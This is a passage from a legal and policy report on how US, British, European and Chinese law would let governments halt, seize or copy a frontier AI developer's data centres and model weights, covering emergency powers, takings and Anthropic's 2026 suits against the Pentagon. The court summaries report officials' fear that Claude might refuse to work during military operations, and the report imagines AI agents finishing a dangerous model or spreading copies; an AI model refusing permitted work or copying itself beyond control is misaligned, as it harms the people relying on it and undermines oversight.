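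The threat of losing grants would have little effect on a frontier developer that depends on investors and customers. Government contracts might give officials more influence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests adding AI safety conditions to federal contracts, and perhaps barring contractors from doing business with companies that ignore some or all of those conditions. It calls this ban novel and aggressive but says it would probably survive in court.

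In the hypothetical case, the developer's chip suppliers and construction firms might have federal contracts. If officials made a cap on automated research a condition of those contracts, the developer could lose those companies by refusing the cap. But agencies would need time to add the condition, and the research could continue in the meantime.

### Conditions that made control workable

Nuclear research was unusually easy to control because nobody could sustain a chain reaction without uranium or plutonium, and Congress gave the government ownership of fissionable material before a private nuclear industry existed. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to fissile material. The comparison is partly right, because only a few factories can make the chips and frontier research uses huge numbers of them. But private companies already own the chips, and better algorithms could reduce the number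 each experiment needs.

Frontier AI research takes place in a small number of large data centres, which would help a government control it. Inspectors could probably visit all of one American developer's domestic sites within days. During the Second World War, officials could concentrate nuclear work at a few guarded sites such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Guarding a data centre would achieve less if a copy of the model's weights already existed elsewhere.

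Officials could control wartime nuclear research and most of the virus experiments because the state funded them. Most frontier AI research is privately funded, so officials would need a legal power over the company or its equipment. Governments have used such powers on people who took no government money, as in Nicolai's case and the radio closures, though Nicolai received a secrecy order only because he applied for a patent.

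War also made people more willing to comply. The physicists who withheld their papers feared a German bomb, whereas the cryptographers of 1978 worked in peacetime and got the secrecy orders on their work lifted within months. A credible warning might persuade some AI developers to cooperate, especially if their staff shared the government's fears. But Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939 was enough to end Szilard's first attempt at secrecy, and an AI developer would likewise have reason to refuse a pause if it expected even one serious competitor to continue.

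## What American courts would allow

A developer that received a halt order would probably obey it, because wilful disobedience could be a crime, and sue the same day. Suppose that in the hypothetical case the Commerce Department issued a directive under the Defense Production Act, barring the developer for thirty days from using its 200,000 US accelerators for experiments run by AI agents, and that the government's lawyers argued as a fallback that the president has inherent power to protect the country even if the Act doesn't cover the order. The developer would dispute both claims of authority, argue that the order violated its constitutional rights, and ask the judge to suspend it until the lawsuit was over.

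### The steel seizure

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike was due to begin. His lawyers relied on his constitutional powers, not on a statute. A district judge, David Pine, ruled against him on 29 April, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the Supreme Court considered the case. On 2 June, after the government had held the mills for 55 days, the justices ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful.

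Lawyers still use the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. His power is then at its greatest.

2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own constitutional authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.

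3. The president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. His power is then at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here, because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

If the judge found that Congress had not authorised the directive, the government's fallback argument would be weak. Congress has set conditions for controlling scarce materials and let the Defense Production Act's requisition title expire, so the developer could say the president was ignoring limits Congress had chosen. The government could reply that Congress has never considered a halt to automated AI research, which would at least put the order in the zone of twilight. Its claim would be stronger if the agents were already attacking military networks, since courts have long accepted that a president can repel an attack without waiting for Congress.

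### How judges read broad statutes

Most of the argument over authority would therefore be about the wording of the Defense Production Act. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to interpret statutes themselves. Commerce's regulations say a directive can require a company to stop using its facilities, but a judge would now decide independently whether the Act's power to "allocate" facilities extends that far. Officials would keep some latitude, because under *Loper Bright* Congress can give agencies discretion with words such as "appropriate", and the Act lets the president do what is "necessary or appropriate" for national defense.

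The major questions doctrine could also help the developer. It requires the government to have clear authorisation from Congress before using an old or vague statute for something of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court has relied on this reasoning to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs, citing the Act's power to "regulate" importation. All six justices in the majority agreed that Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to include them, as it does in other laws, and that a power to regulate does not ordinarily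 include a power to tax.

Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. They rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. In the main dissent, Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued for a foreign affairs exception to the doctrine. The developer therefore could not count on five votes for applying the doctrine to a halt order. It would do better to argue first that the ordinary meaning of "allocate" does not include leaving machines idle.

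The decision would still allow some uses of IEEPA against the developer. The Act never mentions tariffs, but it expressly covers the use of foreign-linked property, so an order against the Gulf data centre would have a firm basis. For the American sites, the developer could point out that the majority described the Act's powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. A developer running experiments on its own machines in the United States is neither a foreign actor nor engaged in foreign commerce, even if a foreign bank helped pay for the chips.

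Novelty would count against the directive under the Defense Production Act. No president has used the allocation power to stop dangerous research, and Roberts thought it telling that none had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. The government could answer that a thirty-day halt at one company is tiny compared with tariffs that it expected to reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion. But judges also consider how far the claimed power would reach. A power to idle any facility whose research Commerce considered dangerous would also cover drug companies and universities. An order against one narrow class of experiments would be easier to defend than an indefinite halt covering the whole industry.

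### Publishing research and running computers

The developer would probably also claim that the halt violated its freedom of speech. It would cite two cases from the 1990s, when people needed a government licence to post encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, won in 1999 before a federal appeals panel, which reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed the rules and the court never ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which remains a precedent, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government can regulate this function if it has an important enough reason and does not restrict much more speech than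 necessary.

The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They upheld it because Congress was concerned that China could collect data on 170 million American users, a substantial reason unrelated to what people said on the app. They also gave weight to Congress's prediction of that danger. Judges had blocked President Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok, but those orders relied on IEEPA, which exempts informational materials. Congress wrote the later law specifically for apps like TikTok, and no comparable law would support a halt order against an AI developer.

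A court's ruling would depend largely on what the order prohibited. If it barred researchers from publishing a paper on automated research, a judge would treat it as a prior restraint and require the government to present very strong evidence of harm, as it had to in the 1979 *Progressive* case. A ban on publishing the model weights would be easier to defend, because people run weights but can't read them the way they read source code.

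An order to stop running experiments restricts what machines do. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court found no First Amendment obstacle to closing a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped book sales there. The developer could argue that its researchers produce ideas through experiments, and that the government was stopping the experiments because of the knowledge they would yield. But the Supreme Court has not recognised a general right to conduct experiments, and the argument would be weaker still for work that agents did with little human involvement. In an early ruling in a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Commerce would therefore be wise to leave publication out of the directive.

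### Notice, hearings and exemptions from review

The Fifth Amendment ordinarily entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives it of liberty or property. In an emergency, officials can act first if they provide a prompt hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let inspectors immediately stop a mine that put the public in imminent danger. The mine's operator could request temporary relief and get a decision within five days. A halt order with a similar hearing would have a good chance of surviving a due process claim.

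The developer would also be entitled to see some of the evidence. In 2014 an appeals court held that Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, should have had access to the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its wind farm projects. Officials could keep classified intelligence from the developer's lawyers and show it privately to the judge. But much of the evidence would describe the developer's own agents, so officials would have less reason to withhold it.

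Courts normally review federal agencies' decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can set aside a decision if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required procedure, or was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that it failed to give a reasoned explanation supported by evidence. The president is not an agency under this law, so companies usually sue the officials who carry out his instructions.

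Export control decisions are largely exempt from this review, because the Export Control Reform Act excludes them from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside their powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. Because of the exemption, the mismatch between Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic and the military-intelligence rule would help a challenger less than it would in an ordinary case.

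The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from ordinary rule-making procedures, but it does not similarly shield orders from judicial review. Officials might therefore choose an export control letter, which courts have less power to review, over a directive that would actually stop the experiments.

### Whether an emergency exists

Judges rarely question a president's declaration that an emergency exists. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that whether conditions at the southern border amounted to an emergency was a political question that courts could not decide. In the tariff litigation the government argued that courts could not review the president's declarations. The Supreme Court did not need to decide this, because it ruled that IEEPA did not authorise tariffs even in an emergency.

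Judges are more willing to examine the other conditions in a statute. In May 2025, for example, the Court of International Trade ruled that the drug-trafficking tariffs did not "deal with" the declared threat, as IEEPA requires, because they only pressed foreign governments to act. In the invented case, a judge would probably accept an official finding that automated research was dangerous, but might well question whether leaving 200,000 accelerators idle would relieve a shortage of chips.

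In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about rent control in Washington after the First World War, the Supreme Court said that a law depending on an emergency can cease to operate if the facts change. If inspectors found after two weeks that the warning was wrong, the developer could argue that the directive no longer had a basis, even if it had not yet expired.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon

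Judges have already had to assess a national security claim against an AI company. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's ultimatum, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate what the government buys.

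On 9 March Anthropic challenged the FASCSA designation in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) and the other measures in a district court in California. In both cases, the company claimed that the government had exceeded its statutory authority, retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process.

The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while a case continues. She noted in her opinion that no domestic company had ever received the section 3252 designation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it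 was supposed to justify. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access or change a model after delivery.

Lin concluded that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them. Days earlier, the officials had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and one wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, since it could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. The government had shown no urgency that justified skipping this step.

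The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority read "any person" to include a supplier without hostile intent. The majority also held that Hegseth's failure to follow FASCSA's notice procedures was harmless, and that he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

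The two courts drew different conclusions from much the same record. The D.C. Circuit thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin attributed what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The D.C. Circuit also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to influence the model through training and updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

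Steptoe adds that the D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguity in FASCSA in the government's favour because national security was involved. That is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, under which judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree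 to the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the California injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under FASCSA.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling would give the government only limited help in the invented case, because it concerned what the Pentagon buys, and governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers. A halt order would control what a company does with its own machines. Lin made a similar distinction when she treated the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic as regulation of private business, which went beyond the government's powers as a customer. A halt order would also be vulnerable if officials had publicly insulted the developer or singled it out from equally automated rivals because of its politics.

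### Whether a ruling would come in time

The developer would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours. The order lasts up to fourteen days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time without the other side's consent. To get a preliminary injunction, the developer would have to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. It could argue that competitors would overtake it during the halt and that no later payment could restore its lead.

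The public interest would be the government's strongest argument. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar training that environmental groups said harmed whales, because it thought the need for realistic training clearly outweighed that harm. A judge who took the warning seriously might leave a halt in place even if the developer had the better reading of the statute.

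Earlier cases show how much the timing can vary:

| Government action | First order blocking it | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 1952 | After 21 days, but suspended on appeal | Supreme Court ruled it unlawful after 55 days |
| WeChat prohibitions, September 2020 | After 1 day | President Biden revoked the WeChat order in June 2021 |
| IEEPA tariffs, from February 2025 | After about 4 months, but suspended on appeal | Supreme Court ruled them unlawful after more than a year |
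| Measures against Anthropic challenged in California, from 27 February 2026 | After 27 days | District court ruled against them after 181 days |
| FASCSA designation of Anthropic, 3 March 2026 | None | D.C. Circuit upheld it after 206 days |
| Export control letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | None | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

A thirty-day halt could easily end before any court ruled on its legality. When Commerce withdrew the June letter, the customer's lawsuit against it was only a week old. Judges usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they can continue if the government is likely to repeat an action that always ends before they can review it. That exception would matter if Commerce issued one thirty-day directive after another.

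A victory might also help only the developer that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot issue injunctions protecting people who are not parties to a case. If Commerce had sent the same directive to five frontier developers and one won in court, the other four might need to sue separately or join a class action. The winner could then run its experiments while its competitors were still under orders to stop.

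### How much judges should defer

The case for deference is partly that wrongly lifting a halt could do more harm than wrongly leaving it in place. The developer may lose money and perhaps its lead if the halt stays, but if a judge lifts it, the agents may finish a dangerous model or spread copies that no later ruling can recall. Officials may also have intelligence that the company lacks, and judges have little experience of evaluating AI systems. Roberts acknowledged a similar limit in *Learning Resources*, writing that the justices claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (Carolina Journal, *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin's August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over the military's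 use of essential technology.

Opponents of deference can point out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis. Officials can also be wrong about the technology. In the California case, the Pentagon gave up its main claim about Claude only after Anthropic had explained in court how its models work. A government reacting to a warning within days could make a similar mistake, such as confusing agents that write routine software with agents that design new models. Giving the developer a hearing would be one of the quickest ways to catch such a mistake.

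Courts have much stronger reasons to defer to officials about the danger than about the law. Officials may know better than a judge what the agents could do next week, but that knowledge doesn't help determine what Congress meant by "allocate" in 1950. Their advantage on the facts also shrinks as inspectors collect evidence. A judge could leave the halt in place for a week based largely on what officials say, then require them to prove the danger in a closed hearing where the developer's engineers could respond.

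## Seizing computers and model weights, and who pays

A halt order would leave the machines with their owner. If officials did not trust the developer to obey, or feared that someone would steal the model, they might want to occupy the data centres or copy the model weights. They would need legal authority, and they would probably have to pay. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A court can also treat a restriction as a taking if it harms the owner severely enough, so the cost of a halt depends partly on how officials carry it out.

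### Powers to take possession

The Defense Production Act's requisition title would have been the obvious authority, but it lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to Levin's 2025 testimony to Congress. It covered materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Title I, which remains, does not let the government take over a plant. The New Republic's opinion article *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* therefore overstates the Act's remaining powers when it argues that the president can still use it to conscript any technology with a military application.

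Two other statutes do let the president take over a plant, but only after its owner has refused or failed to fill a defence order. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. The president must determine that prompt delivery of certain goods is in the interest of national security, and then place an order. If the company does not fill it, he can take "immediate possession" of the plant and run it to produce the goods. But Congress must have authorised the goods exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. For any order above $25 million, the statute also requires the president to notify Congress and wait for 60 days of its session, during which either house can disapprove. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single house cannot veto executive action this way, but the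 notice and the wait may still apply. At the $2 per accelerator per hour assumed earlier, an order for all 200,000 US accelerators would pass $25 million on its third day.

The mobilisation provision in title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, has no spending threshold or waiting period, but it applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It defines neither condition, so the developer and the government could disagree about whether an undeclared conflict was enough. If a company refuses an order, the president can seize a plant that makes, or could readily be converted to make, arms or other necessary supplies for the armed forces. Under both statutes, the government owes the owner rent, and refusing an order is punishable by up to three years in prison.

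Neither statute fits the hypothetical case well. Both concern manufactured goods, while a data centre mainly provides a computing service. Both are also meant to get things made, so a president who seized a data centre under section 18 and switched it off would not be operating it "for the production of such articles or materials". A developer could also avoid seizure by filling the government's order.

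The U.S. Code section *Patent and copyright cases* limits what the owner of a patent or copyright can do once the government is using its work. The owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", but cannot get an injunction to stop the use, even by a contractor acting with the government's consent. The section gives officials no right to enter a building or copy anything, but if they already had a developer's training code, copyright law would not stop them from asking another laboratory to run it. The section does not mention trade secrets, and trade secret law is the developer's main legal protection for its weights. It also excludes claims that arise in foreign countries.

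### Occupying a business

The government can take possession before it pays. The owner can sue for compensation afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims, normally within six years, and the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, covers most awards. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that judges should not block a taking for public use if the owner can claim compensation later. In the first week after a seizure, a takings claim would therefore help the developer less than an argument that officials had no authority to act.

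Most of the rules on temporary occupation come from the Second World War. In 1942 the War Department wanted a Chicago warehouse that General Motors leased to store car parts. The government went to court on 8 June, won the right to immediate possession that day and had the space by 19 June. A jury awarded the company $38,597.86, roughly the long-term rent for empty floor space. General Motors said it had spent more than $46,000 moving out and lost fixtures worth more than $31,000, while it still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent.

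In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the jury's measure of compensation. It held that the government owed the price a long-term tenant would charge a short-term occupant, which would reflect the cost of clearing the space. The government also had to pay separately for fixtures and permanent equipment it destroyed or damaged, but not for lost goodwill or harm to the company's business.

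In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court was more generous to a laundry that the Army had occupied under a lease it renewed until 1946. The Court approved a jury's award of $70,000 a year in rent, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. It said the government must also pay for any transferable value in the laundry's customer routes, because the government had in effect taken those over too. A developer that lost cloud customers during an occupation could make a similar claim. It would have a much weaker claim for profits it hoped to make from a model it had never released.

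Officials could also leave the managers in place and make them work for the government. In May 1943 the US government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike and required mine officials to act as its agents. One operator, Pewee Coal, lost $36,128.96 during the five months of government control. A lower court awarded the company $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to the government's decisions.

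In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government's seizure of a coal mine was a taking, but they disagreed about how much it owed. Four thought the government should bear the losses of any business it runs. Justice Reed, whose vote decided the case, thought it should pay only for losses it caused, and the other four would have awarded nothing. The difference could be worth billions of dollars if officials took over a frontier developer that was spending far more than it earned.

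### Closing a business without occupying it

On 8 October 1942 the US War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close. Their owners had seven days to stop opening new ground and sixty days to stop everything except maintenance. The Board wanted to free equipment and skilled miners for mining copper and other metals needed for the war. The owners kept their mines and machinery but could not use them to mine gold until June 1945.

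The U.S. Supreme Court denied the mine owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). It ruled that the government had not taken the mines, because it never occupied or used them and the closure was a reasonable wartime regulation. The government had estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if it lost. Justice Harlan dissented, objecting to making payment depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag" when the government had already got all it wanted from the mines by closing them.

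The gold mine order could also help the government defend its authority to issue a halt order. The Board relied partly on the Second War Powers Act of 1942, and Levin notes that Congress modelled many provisions of the Defense Production Act on the wartime laws. The Board banned mines from using equipment they already had, so the government could cite the ban as evidence that powers over scarce resources had long included closing facilities. But the Board, like later users of the Defense Production Act, wanted to move scarce resources to more urgent work.

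The leading peacetime case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The Supreme Court held that 32 months of building moratoria around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking. Judges must instead weigh the cost to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The majority added that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

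A ninety-day ban on experiments run by agents would probably require no payment under that test, especially if the developer could still use the machines for customers and other research. The danger would also strengthen the government's case. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying because they carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards. An indefinite ban on all use of the machines would be much harder to defend without payment, because advanced chips lose value quickly even when idle.

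A developer that proved the halt unlawful might still receive no compensation. In *Central Eureka*, the Court observed that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction, not compensation. An injunction would do little for the developer once a ninety-day order had expired.

### The price of ninety days

Suppose officials found a lawful way to occupy the invented developer's American data centres for ninety days. Rental prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, so this sum uses the same assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour:

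200,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 90 days × $2 = $864 million

Each extra dollar on the hourly price would add $432 million. Under the *General Motors* rule, the developer could ask for more than the ordinary contract price because it would have to move its own work and its customers' data at short notice. The government would also owe compensation for damaged machines. The government could reasonably ask to pay less if it covered the electricity, which rental prices usually include. At 280 megawatts and an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, ninety days of power would cost about $42 million.

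If officials left the machines in place and ordered the developer to stop its experiments, they would probably owe nothing. The developer might lose as much machine time as it would in a seizure, and it would still have to pay its staff, landlords and lenders. The government therefore has a strong financial reason to order a halt rather than take possession, as Harlan's dissent implies. There is a case for paying anyway, because a developer that expected compensation would have less reason to hide machines or fight the order in court. But the developer could not count on Congress to help later. In 1945 members of Congress began introducing bills to compensate the gold mine owners, but the law Congress passed in 1952, as the Supreme Court read it, did no more than let them sue after the usual deadline had passed.

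### Copying the weights

Model weights are harder to value because the developer would still have its own copy. The *General Motors* opinion describes a taking as the owner's loss of property, not the government's gain, which suggests that copying the weights takes nothing. But it also defines property as a group of rights over a thing, and a trade secret is valuable mainly because its owner can keep others from using it, so copying could still be a taking.

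In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. The company had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to register pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and could disclose some of it to the public. The Court reasoned that a company loses its property in a trade secret once others can see or use the secret. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 a statute guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 the company knew what the agency might do with new data, so it had no claim if it submitted the data anyway.

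How much the government owed for the weights would therefore depend on what it did with them. If officials sealed a copy to preserve evidence, the developer would lose little, and a court might treat the copying like a demand for business records. The New Republic proposes putting government-appointed directors on AI companies' boards, with access to all documents about AI development, and similarly calls this "a collection of intelligence" and not a taking. If an agency ran the model for its own work, the developer could claim roughly what a licence would have cost. If officials gave the weights to a competitor, the developer could say it had lost the secret altogether. Theft from a government server could do the same damage, but the developer would have a weaker takings claim, because takings law does not generally cover the government's negligence.

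Any of these losses would be hard to value. An unreleased model has no market price. The cost of training a replacement is a poor measure of the loss, since the developer doesn't need one, and courts usually exclude lost profits. The value would also fall quickly as newer models overtook the copied one, so the government and the developer might argue for years about what the weights had been worth in a particular month.

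### Compensation in Britain, Europe and China

British law has long distinguished between taking property under a statute and taking it under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise without Parliament's authority. In 1916 the War Office occupied De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London and denied that its owners had a legal right to compensation. The House of Lords ruled in 1920 that the government could not rely on the prerogative when a statute already regulated such takings and required compensation.

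For a time, the prerogative did not let the government avoid paying for destruction either. In 1942 British forces destroyed Burmah Oil's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords held in 1964, by three votes to two, that the company was entitled to compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retrospectively abolished that right for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. The US Supreme Court had also refused compensation, in 1952, for oil depots that the American army had destroyed in Manila.

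The 1965 Act does not cover peacetime, so if ministers used the prerogative to destroy a company's model after a warning, the company could still rely on the *Burmah Oil* ruling to claim compensation. Ministers would be more likely to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations to take or destroy property with or without compensation.

Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights also binds Britain and all EU countries. It protects companies' possessions as well as people's. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights said that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate, though important public aims can justify paying less than the market price. If a state only controls how an owner uses property, it must fairly balance the public interest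 against the owner's rights, and compensation is one factor. A state can depart from these rules in a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation "in good time" for anyone deprived of possessions, and it expressly protects intellectual property. The Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. A government that seized a data centre under purely national emergency law might therefore have to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights and its own constitution, but not the Charter.

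Article 13 of China's constitution lets the state expropriate private property (take ownership of it) or requisition it (take it temporarily) in the public interest and in accordance with law. Since 2004, the constitution has required the state to pay compensation. Under Article 245 of the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, the authorities can requisition buildings, land and movable property for urgent needs such as disaster relief and epidemic control. They must return the property after use and compensate the owner, including for loss or damage. Article 117 of the code requires the compensation to be fair and reasonable.

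The list of urgent needs is open-ended, so it could include a warning about AI, but officials would need another law, such as the one on national defence mobilisation, to give them the power and set the procedure. Article 245 applies more clearly to accelerators than to model weights, because the Code treats trade secrets as intellectual property under a separate article and does not make clear whether copying a secret counts as requisitioning it. An owner would also struggle to challenge the requisition law itself, because Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation as unconstitutional.

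### Staff and storage

Officials could keep a seized data centre switched off with guards and a small maintenance crew. To run it, for example to test the developer's model, they would need engineers who knew its software, and none of the American possession statutes lets the government stop those engineers from resigning. The War Production Board had a similar problem with the gold miners, and the Supreme Court later described the number who moved to the mines that needed them as "disappointingly small". Officials could offer generous retention pay, or leave the managers in charge as government agents, as they did at the coal mines, but either choice would make them depend on the people they had decided not to trust with the machines.

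Storing copied weights would create another risk of theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single drive, so officials or a thief could copy it quickly. The agency would need an isolated computer system, strict limits on who could access it and, if it wanted to test the model, its own accelerators. If the main aim was to prevent theft, guarding the developer's existing copy might be safer than creating another one.

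## European Union and member state powers

The European Union can demand access to a frontier developer's models, fine the company and keep its products off the European market. It has no police force and cannot seize a data centre, so any physical measure would fall to one of its 27 member states. The hypothetical developer has no machines in Europe, so the Union's influence would depend mainly on how much the developer wants to sell there.

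### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act is the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks that include "loss of control" and "cyber offense", according to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

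The Commission publishes the current text of the Act online. It can act in four steps:

1. Information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.

2. Evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the department that enforces these rules, to test a model if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending a "qualified alert".

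3. Measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding, a procedure that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares with settlements in EU competition law.

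4. Fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers refusals to provide information, access or requested measures. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

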